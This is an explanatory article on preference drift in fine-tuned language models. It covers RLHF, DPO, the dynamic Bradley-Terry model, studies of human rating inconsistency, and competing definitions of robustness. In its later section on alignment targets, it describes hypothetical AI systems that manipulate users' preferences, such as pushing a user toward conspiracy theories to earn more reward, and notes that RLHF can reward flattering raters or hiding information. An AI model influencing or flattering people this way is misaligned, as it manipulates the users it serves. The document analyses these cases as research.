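# Testing whether fine-tuned language models withstand changes in human preferences

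## What is preference drift, and how does it enter a fine-tuned model?

Preference drift occurs when people's preference between the same two answers to the same question changes over time. It matters for language models because, after a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it by training it further on records of which answers people chose. The best-known family of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The records come from particular people in particular weeks. If the same people would choose differently a year later, the recorded preferences are stale, but neither the records nor the finished model will have changed.

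Most fine-tuning methods rely on the key assumption that preferences are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025, *Right Now, Wrong Then*). But new information, social influence and cultural trends can all change preferences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a broader assumption in RLHF, that preferences are stable and that people can judge answers immediately. RLHF therefore uses a quick comparison in place of the judgement the same person might reach after acting on the answer.

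### From choices to scores

Developers fine-tune models on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the one somebody preferred. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how developers collect these pairs. Typically, a paid labeller talks with a model, gets two replies and marks a preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers reduce the mark to a binary signal before training.

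The winning answer only beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Many teams use another AI model as the judge because human labels are so expensive. These labels may still become outdated, because the judging model reflects whatever its own developers trained it on. Human labels arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a typical contract, so a single purchase covers a short period, but a dataset that pools many purchases can cover years.

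To get from choices to something a model can learn, these methods mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Every answer a to a prompt x has a score r(x, a), and the chance that people prefer a to another answer a′ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The formula can also be used to find the lead from the percentage. If 80% of people prefer A to B, A's lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

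A Stanford textbook on preference learning notes in its *Conclusion* that the logistic shape of the Bradley-Terry model follows from specific assumptions about how people choose, which may not hold in practice. Drift violates a simpler assumption, described in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020), that repeated comparisons of the same two items are independent and identically distributed. The formula doesn't include time, so it gives a comparison made today the same odds as one made five years ago.

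Developers can't observe the scores directly, so they estimate them with a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer on top. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the classic pipeline, they then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, called the reference model. A number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

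### DPO and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, fine-tunes the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through line by line. The classic pipeline looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − τ × (distance of π from the reference model π_ref),

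where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

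r(x, a) = τ log[π*(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is τ times the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to the reference model, known as the implicit reward. DPO puts it where the reward model's score used to be and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For each pair with preferred answer a and rejected answer a′, the loss is

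−log σ( τ log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] − τ log[π(a′ | x)/π_ref(a′ | x)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. When preferences drift and the model has begun to fit the new ones, every old pair that contradicts them counts as an error. Those old pairs then produce larger steps back toward the old preferences than the new pairs produce toward the new ones.

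Drift experiments usually measure reward accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the fine-tuned model gives the labelled winner the higher implicit reward. Guessing scores 50%. Reward accuracy takes little effort to measure because no one has to generate or read any text, but it records only the order of two given answers. A model can rank a pair correctly and still be unlikely to write the better answer. Lambert points out that DPO can widen the gap between the two answers while making the preferred one less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

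By 2026 standards, both the classic pipeline and DPO are older methods, though developers of open models still use DPO. Lambert's examples include Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, which use DPO as one stage among several. He says DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better results. Findings from an experiment on DPO therefore may not apply to the strongest current systems. Findings about the Bradley-Terry step are more likely to apply, since a reward model fitted to pooled, undated pairs also can't distinguish old preferences from new ones.

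### Adding a date

The repair to the formula is short. Give each preference pair a time t, and let the score depend on it:

P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

This is the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians built for sport, where teams get better and worse. According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied it to competition results in 1994, and a version with Bayesian updates underlies the Glicko rating system. Son and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning of language models. They label the training pairs with times from 1 to T − 1, and T is the present, whose preferences the fine-tuned model should match.

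The time-dependent reward r(x, a, t) is hard to estimate. Bong and colleagues explain that fitting a separate model to each date fails because a date may have only one match, and a team that has never won gets a score of minus infinity. They instead blend results from neighbouring dates. Language data look harder still. Two football teams meet again next season, but people may never judge the same two answers to a given prompt twice, so any estimate of change must rely on the reward model generalising from similar pairs.

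A worked example shows what happens without the date. Suppose 80% of people preferred answer A to answer B when developers gathered the first half of a dataset, and 40% prefer A now. The dataset holds equal numbers of comparisons from both periods. An undated Bradley-Terry model has one score gap with which to account for all of them, and the gap that makes the records most probable is the one that reproduces the overall share of choices for A:

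(0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

The fitted probability that people prefer A is 60%, which matches neither the old share nor the current one. It also ranks A above B, although most people now prefer B. With test labels drawn from today's population, a model that ranks A first has a reward accuracy of 40% on this comparison, against 60% for one that ranks B first. The old data would have to make up less than a quarter of the total for the fitted probability to fall below 50% and rank B first.

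The consequence for the language model can be large. Son and colleagues set τ to 0.1 in their language-model experiments. At that value, a model that fitted the 60% exactly would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, compared with the reference model. Today's preferences call for dividing those odds by 58. (Real training stops short of an exact fit, so these are the figures the loss aims at, not a forecast.)

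Undated records don't show whether preferences have changed, because a population that had always split 60 to 40 would produce the same data. As Son and colleagues observe, an ordinary training method therefore treats changes of preference as label noise. It also gives old pairs as much weight as new ones. Son and colleagues instead use the date of each pair to give older pairs less weight.

### What else can look like drift

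People also contradict themselves for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that participants who judged the same kidney-transplant dilemma several times within about two weeks changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average. Some of these changes may come from reflection and others from fatigue or inattention, and it is hard to tell which from the choices alone. The paper argues that an AI system should follow the changes that come from reflection and ignore the others.

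Still, random inconsistency and drift affect a majority differently. If 80% prefer A and a tenth of all labels flip at random, the records show 74% for A. More flipping brings the figure closer to 50%, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Drift can put B ahead, so treating it as noise is a mistake. Conservative DPO, a variant that allows for a fixed share of mistaken labels, would still treat A as preferred given the 60% in the worked example.

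A change in who does the labelling is harder to distinguish from a change in opinion. Suppose 90% of one group prefer A, 30% of another do, and neither group's opinions change. When the first group supplies five of every six raters, 80% of the pool prefers A. When it supplies one in six, 40% does. These are the same percentages as in the worked example. Son and colleagues count a change in raters' demographics as a cause of drift, and the fitted formula is the same whether the opinions or the raters changed. Under a stricter definition, which compares the same population at two dates, this is a change of sample. If the model's users have changed along with the raters, the model should follow the new labels. If a contractor has merely started hiring somewhere else, following the new labels would move the model away from its users' preferences.

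A reward model can also get worse while preferences stay the same, because the prompts or the answers have changed. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens within a single training run. The language model's answers become less like those used to train the reward model, and the reward model gradually loses its ability to tell good new answers from bad ones. The paper's fix teaches the reward model to distinguish between new answers while preserving its preferences on the original pairs. This is sensible if the original labels still hold, but under preference drift it would preserve outdated preferences.

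### Sudden, gradual and late changes

Preferences can change almost overnight, as they might when a safety recall changes which medical advice people want to hear, or gradually, as manners and political attitudes tend to. Simulations represent an abrupt change as a change point, the time step at which labels switch from the old preferences to the new. The method of Bong and colleagues assumes smooth change, which justifies using data from neighbouring dates. Around an abrupt switch, this would mix old and new preferences. Son and colleagues assume less in their theory, limiting only the total change over the whole period and allowing it to happen at any time, even all in one step.

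It also matters whether preferences change before or after the last training pair. If they change during the period the data cover, and the pairs are dated, a better method can in principle detect the change and favour the more recent preferences. If they change after the model's release, no reweighting of the old pairs can recover the new preferences, and a frozen model, whose weights its developers no longer update, continues to reflect the earlier ones. Son and colleagues state that they train on a fixed dataset and test against preferences at time T, just after the data end. They then describe users interacting with a static model aligned to their past preferences.

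## Do people's preferences change enough to matter?

A change in one person's answer counts as preference drift only if it lasts, and it affects a fine-tuned model much only if other people change in the same direction. The kidney-transplant study by Keswani and colleagues, which followed individuals for about a week, gives direct evidence on whether changes last but much less on whether people change in the same direction.

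### Asking the same question again

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and asked each to complete five sessions, with up to three days between them. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and analysed the 404 who had at least three valid sessions. Only 132 people finished all five sessions, taking an average of about 8.4 days from start to finish.

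The researchers showed people the same six scenarios in every session, twice each. They shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the scenarios. In the two easiest scenarios, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

Response stability is the share of times a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who saw a scenario ten times and picked patient A eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5. The written definition describes the share of answers that differ from the usual one, but the formula uses the share that match it. The 6–20% average mentioned earlier is the share that differ, which was higher in scenarios with more trade-offs.

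These percentages could arise even if nobody's preferences changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose score for A is 1.39 points higher than their score for B will pick B a fifth of the time, even if those scores never change. Response stability also pools all of a person's answers, so two different answers within one 22-minute session count the same as two given a week apart.

Repeats within a session do offer a way to separate wavering from change. Let p be the chance that a person picks A on one date, and q the chance on a later date. Two answers from the first date differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two from the later date with probability 2q(1 − q), and one from each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtract the average same-date rate from the rate between dates, and what remains is

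[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If someone wavers between two answers but their underlying preference stays the same, they will contradict themselves as often when asked twice on the same date as when asked on two different dates. If their chance of choosing A falls from 80% to 40%, they will contradict themselves on average 40% of the time within a date and 56% of the time between dates. The 16-point difference is the square of the 0.4 change in probability. This comparison only works if people don't remember their earlier answer and repeat it. The 6–20% figure includes disagreement from both wavering and real change, so it is an upper limit on drift and probably well above the true amount.

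Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was greater when a participant's fitted scores for the two patients were close, when the participant weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer. The link with close scores is weak support for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts that even someone with fixed preferences would waver most when the scores are close.

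### Changes in how people decide

A participant might also change what they care about, for example by giving more weight to waiting time. To detect this, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

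If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.6.

Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, with a correlation of −0.12 between stability and elapsed time. The text calls this correlation "positive", and the version that Keswani and colleagues published at the AAAI-26 conference repeats both the word and the number. The word is a mistake, since the caption of the plot in the AAAI-26 version describes a negative correlation and decreasing stability.

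The correlation is also small. Its square is about 0.014, so elapsed time accounts for between 1 and 2% of the variation in ranks. A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two such models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. But that imprecision should be about the same whether sessions are two or eight days apart, so the decline over time is better evidence of real change than the overall level of disagreement.

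The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, giving four groups. "Unstable" means less stable than the median participant, so about half of any population would get the label. The error in the table is the share of a person's later choices that a small neural network trained on their first session predicts incorrectly. The error figures are calculated from the published regression, assuming its logarithm is natural.

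| Answers to repeated scenarios | Fitted models | People | Error 10 questions after training | Error 240 questions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | 15% | 17% |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | 23% | 23% |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | 17% | 22% |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | 27% | 31% |

People with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, which could again come from either fatigue or reflection. People with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable used the most features and changed the weights most. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in these people's weights. But this total adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and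 some of the correlation comes from how the shift is measured.

### Do predictions get worse with time?

Networks based on the Bradley-Terry model, each trained on four-fifths of one person's answers and tested on the rest, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. The gap between the same two groups was 5 points, and GPT-2 predicted all four groups worse than the individual networks did. Neither gap is evidence of drift by itself, because people whose preferences stay the same can still answer inconsistently. If someone always has an 80% chance of picking A over B, even the best possible prediction is wrong a fifth of the time.

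Training on one session and testing on later ones is a more direct test. For the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training after training on session 1, 3 or 4. The rise was just short of significance for session 2 (p = 0.06). The table shows modest increases of 2 to 5 points in three groups and no increase in the fourth, over four further sessions and about a week. Differences between people were much larger. The most predictable group had a lower error at the end of the week than the least predictable group had at the start.

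The study provides evidence of a small loss of accuracy within days. It can't show how large the loss would be after a year, and Keswani and colleagues say that changes might be larger over longer periods. Their participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases, and they may behave differently from medical professionals. The test over time also didn't use a language model, because a single session provided too little data to fine-tune one usefully.

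### How much of the change is measurement?

Ratings of chatbot conversations also contain plenty of inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for it in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 raters in the United States score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted an inconsistency whenever one person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points.

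By this count, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. That overstates the problem, because in 71 of the 136 pairs the prompts or the chatbot's answers differed, and people can reasonably give different answers different scores. Requiring the same prompt, answer and chatbot left 44 cases. In one of them, a person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

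The researchers read all 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning scores that people gave without having any real preference. They judged 14 to be preferences people constructed on the spot, for example by treating a neutral reply about a celebrity as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Four looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. These are judgements about other people's reasons, and the sample contains only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. They do suggest that when someone later gives a different score, there is often no new preference for a model to learn.

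The wording of a prompt also affects its ratings. Three pairs of prompts in *PluriHarms* ask for essentially the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons the same rater's two harm scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a score of 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. A developer who rewrites the prompts between two rounds of labelling could therefore record a shift in ratings even if nobody's opinion had changed.

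Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmful-or-not label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful when most of the panel scored it above 50. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed label when the panel came only from consistent raters and 11 when it came only from inconsistent ones, but they don't explain there how either count relates to the 18.6%.

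"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this result, because no one had to rate anything twice. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 would look inconsistent, so the filter may remove people who make finer distinctions along with people who answer at random.

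The filter also raised the panel's average harm score, because the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Introducing such a filter halfway through a project would therefore make later labels stricter, and this change of raters would also look like drift.

### How the asking shapes the answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they have just given. Fifty participants each compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Many defended the answer they had rejected, including one who praised the accuracy of a reply that described Lucifer as a planet.

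The swap came after the choice, so it did not affect the original label, and people who miss a swap might still choose the same way if asked again. Participants also no longer had the two answers side by side. The experiment is better evidence that people feel little attachment to their judgements of unfamiliar text than that those judgements change. But wording, layout or mood can probably change weakly held preferences more easily. Wu cites earlier work in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted their voting intentions, so asking people about a preference can sometimes change it.

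Stress or fatigue among raters could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) writes the score as r(x, a | s), where s is the rater's state while labelling. This resembles the time-dependent Bradley-Terry formula, with state in place of time. If states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects act like noise that averages out in a large dataset. But if many raters work under the same strain for months, their labels can shift in the same direction.

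The paper proposes a pilot study and a way to audit for the effect of raters' state on their labels, but it does not establish that this effect exists. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation, with less from people who compare chatbot answers. For now, raters' state is a possible explanation to rule out when labels differ between dates, but its effect has not been measured and so cannot be subtracted.

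### How much inconsistency does it take?

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected. Wu reversed a random share of the labels before training, then measured the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

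These thresholds are only loosely comparable to the 6–20% from the kidney study, because the tasks differ and the reversals were added to whatever inconsistency HH-RLHF already contained from its original raters. As in the earlier example of random flips, the learned preference weakened well before the ranking changed, so a developer who watches only accuracy would miss much of the damage.

Which pairs are reversed also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The kidney participants were also least consistent on close comparisons, which suggests that human inconsistency is concentrated where reward models are most sensitive to it. Real inconsistency should do less damage than Wu's reversals, though, because a rater torn between two answers picks the less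 popular one only some of the time.

### Judging an answer after using it

Some people change their assessment of an answer because they have learned more about it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, they gave both ratings for 71 conversations, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. Trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change, and with p = .045 that change could easily be due to chance.

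Ratings of clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet the reported p-value is .068. The p-value would be far smaller if every rating counted as a separate observation, so the test presumably used one average per person, with very few people contributing. The follow-up also asked participants whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to revise their ratings. The researchers describe the findings as exploratory.

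The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed a video to make sense of it and was disappointed with the meal. Both had found out how good the chatbot's answer was, without changing their mind about what makes an answer good.

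A new group of raters who compared the same answers on sight would probably repeat the original mistake, so routine relabelling would miss this kind of change. It is also unclear how the change would affect preference pairs, because the participants rated answers one at a time. If trust in both answers of a pair falls equally, their order stays the same.

### Change over months and years

Opinion surveys show why individual instability and population drift need to be measured separately. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several issues. If answers are this random, many individuals can switch while the overall split stays the same. The split can also move when few people change their minds, as younger people replace older ones.

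The second kind of change matters more for a model that serves a whole population. To measure it, researchers need to ask a new sample of people from the same population to judge the same pairs on each of several dates. Following the same individuals helps explain a change, but their answers may also reflect practice or a wish to be consistent.

The swap experiment provides a small piece of relabelling evidence. Its participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and labellers had agreed with each other about 63% of the time. Wu treats the gap as a sign of unstable labels. Preference drift could explain it, but so could different raters, different instructions or less careful labelling.

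Even if drift were the whole explanation, the agreement rate would not show how many majorities had changed. Suppose every pair originally split 75–25. Two raters from that population would agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, close to the earlier figure. Agreement of 56.1% between old labels and new ones could then arise in at least two ways:

- Every pair now splits about 62–38, and the old majority still holds on all of them.
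- About a quarter of the pairs have reversed to 25–75, and the others have not moved.

If majorities have shrunk without reversing, a model's rankings would still be correct but too confident. If some have reversed, about a quarter of the rankings would be wrong. Researchers need several new judgements of each pair to tell which has happened.

None of these studies tracks one population's choices between the same chatbot answers over years. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or time data needed to check consistency. As a basic check, they recommend that 5–8% of the items each person rates be repeats, in different sessions where possible. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. If developers kept the same repeated pairs in every new batch, they would also build a dated record of preferences,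 and they could use the within-session repeats to estimate how much of any change is noise.

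## What should count as robust when preferences change?

A dated record of preferences would show when majorities had changed. Judging whether a model was robust to the change would also require a definition of "robust", which can mean at least four things here. A model can do well by one definition and badly by another.

### Four meanings and their measures

A model has good *present fit* when it matches what people prefer now, although part of its training data is old. Son and colleagues use "robust" in this sense. Their theoretical measure is regret at time T, the expected reward that a model loses by comparison with the best policy for T. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, so a language model is one.) In symbols,

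R_T = E_x [ E_{a ~ π*_T} r(x, a, T) − E_{a ~ π} r(x, a, T) ]

where E stands for an average, π is the model under test and π*_T is the best policy. Take a pair on which 80% of people now prefer A, which gives A a lead of 1.39. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and that the reference model writes them equally often. With τ at 0.1, the best policy writes A almost every time. A model that exactly fits records from a time when 40% preferred A would write it less than 2% of the time. Its regret would be about 1.36, nearly the whole lead.

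The "best" policy here is the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The regret formula leaves out that penalty, so regret can be negative. With τ at 1, the best policy writes A 80% of the time, and a model that always writes A has a regret of −0.28. That model earns more reward than the best policy by moving further from the reference model, and the extra reward may or may not justify the extra distance.

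Computing regret also requires the true reward function for T, which testers know only in a simulation. With human judges, they have to use a substitute, such as the share of people who agree with the model's choice.

*Durability* describes how a frozen model performs after its release. Testers measure the model's accuracy against labels from time T + k and plot it against k. The rise in prediction error across the later sessions of the kidney study is a small example with real people. The height of the curve matters as well as its slope, since a model that ranks answers at random has a flat curve at 50%. The curve can also fall even when no other policy would do better. For example, if the share of people who prefer A drops from 80% to 60%, so does agreement with a model that always gives A, but always giving A is still the best policy. Plotting the gap between the frozen model's accuracy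 and the best possible score at each date removes this effect.

*Worst-case performance* is the lowest score a model could get if preferences moved by up to a stated distance from the training ones, such as 40 percentage points of the population. Testers look for the shift within that distance that lowers the score most. This doesn't require predicting which way preferences will move, but the result depends heavily on the distance chosen.

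*Selectivity* means following some preference changes and ignoring others, such as those caused by tired raters or manipulation. Measuring it requires both the share of changes worth following that the model follows and the share of all other changes that it follows. A model that never updates scores 0% on both measures and one that adopts every new label scores 100% on both, so neither is selective.

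### Where the measures conflict

Suppose that 80% of people prefer A now and that only 40% may prefer it later. If a model gives A with probability q, and a share p of people prefer A, the expected agreement is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

That comes to 0.2 + 0.6q now and 0.6 − 0.2q after the change. The two are equal when q = 0.5, which also makes the lower of the two as high as possible.

| Policy | Agreement now | Agreement after the change | Worse of the two |
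|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Always giving A fits present preferences best, while tossing a coin has the best worst case. Compared with always giving A, tossing a coin scores 30 points lower today and 10 points higher after the change.

Flipping a coin is a poor choice for anyone who can put a probability on the change. If that probability is w, always giving A has an expected agreement of 0.8 − 0.4w, and always giving B has 0.2 + 0.4w. One of them beats 50% at every value of w except 0.75, where all three policies tie. The coin makes sense only for someone who has no idea what w is, or who needs a guarantee more than a good average. The best worst-case policy also depends on the stated distance. If at most 25 percentage points of the population could move, at least 55% would still prefer A, and always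 giving A would be the best policy even in the worst case.

Durability can conflict in the same way with how well a model fits current preferences. Suppose a developer must release one frozen model for a year and knows that preferences will change after a month. A model that always gives B would reach about 57% agreement over the year, compared with 43% for one that always gives A, but during the first month it would give four in five users the answer they like less.

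All of this assumes that the later preferences should count. If a manipulation campaign caused the fall to 40%, the later labels are the wrong standard, and a model that was right to keep giving A would appear to fail on a durability curve.

### Whose preferences, and from when?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider which preferences to score against, mostly for a single person. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her later one, but not both.

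Reinforcement learning normally describes its problems as Markov decision processes. At each step there is a state of the world, the system takes an action, a new state follows with some probability, and a single unchanging function gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ. The result is a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The total reward is still a sum over steps,

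R_?(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_?(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

but now somebody has to decide which θ goes in place of each question mark. The decision is harmless if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

Their main example is a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would currently score exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If each step counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, continued exposure loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so converting him is the best policy over a horizon of three steps or more.

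Most people would object to that, but not because of the numbers. Carroll and colleagues show that other stories fit the same mathematical structure, and that in some of them the influence seems desirable. (One could imagine a music teacher and a pupil who at first hates practising.) They conclude that the structure alone may sometimes not be enough to determine the right choice of θ.

They then compare eight alignment targets:

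| Target | Preferences used to score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can entrench old preferences, or satisfy them at the later person's expense |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them badly |
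| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with a ban on altering their natural course | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that designers treat as correct | Somebody has to justify the choice, and influence away from that set remains possible |
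| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it over long conversations is closer to initial reward.

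Optimising initial reward can be unsafe, even though a system that ignores later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that optimises this ambition will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him after he finds that he dislikes the life, which gives him a reward of −10 per step.

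Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case with two sets of preferences, where the person can't return from the new set to the old. They prove that if the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always favours the change. Planning only one step ahead would spare Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which brings immediate reward but reduces trust later.

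ParetoUD is the target closest to worst-case performance. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, under every reward function the person could come to have. A UD policy meets ParetoUD if no other UD policy does better under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another.

The pair with answers A and B shows how strict this is. Suppose the two reward functions are agreement with the population before and after the change, and "doing nothing" means keeping the current model. Giving A more often raises the first reward and lowers the second, and giving A less often does the opposite. So only the current policy passes, whatever it is.

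Kanwal and Tran (2026) make this complaint more generally in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that robustness alone makes alignment trivial because inaction always passes. Carroll and colleagues also name conservatism as the target's main weakness, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's well-being subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much she would regret the course of events in hindsight, judging by her final preferences.

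Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back on the change in his preferences with approval. Kanwal and Tran also require that preferences rest on sound beliefs and that manipulation stay within bounds. Any protection for Bob would have to come from these requirements, which depend on telling manipulation from acceptable influence.

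Carroll and colleagues use only small, invented examples. These prove that each target can fail, which was their purpose, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves.

Much of this is about influence, which a test on a fixed dataset leaves out because the model's output can't change existing labels. The test still raises the question of which time's preferences should count. Son and colleagues place their target between privileged reward, because it singles out the preferences of time T, and initial reward, because the released model keeps to those preferences afterwards. *static vs dynamic alignment*, a research project with the Oxford Future Impact Group, calls this outcome static alignment and argues that it is the most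 likely result of training. The project considers dynamic alignment, which tracks what a person currently wants, preferable. Bob's case is a reason for caution about dynamic alignment, because if a system can influence what people want, tracking their current wants may also reward it for changing them.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Bob's case seems wrong largely because of how his preferences changed. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract from a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately. AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change. Models risk preventing legitimate change when they hold people to their earlier values, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call value lock-in.

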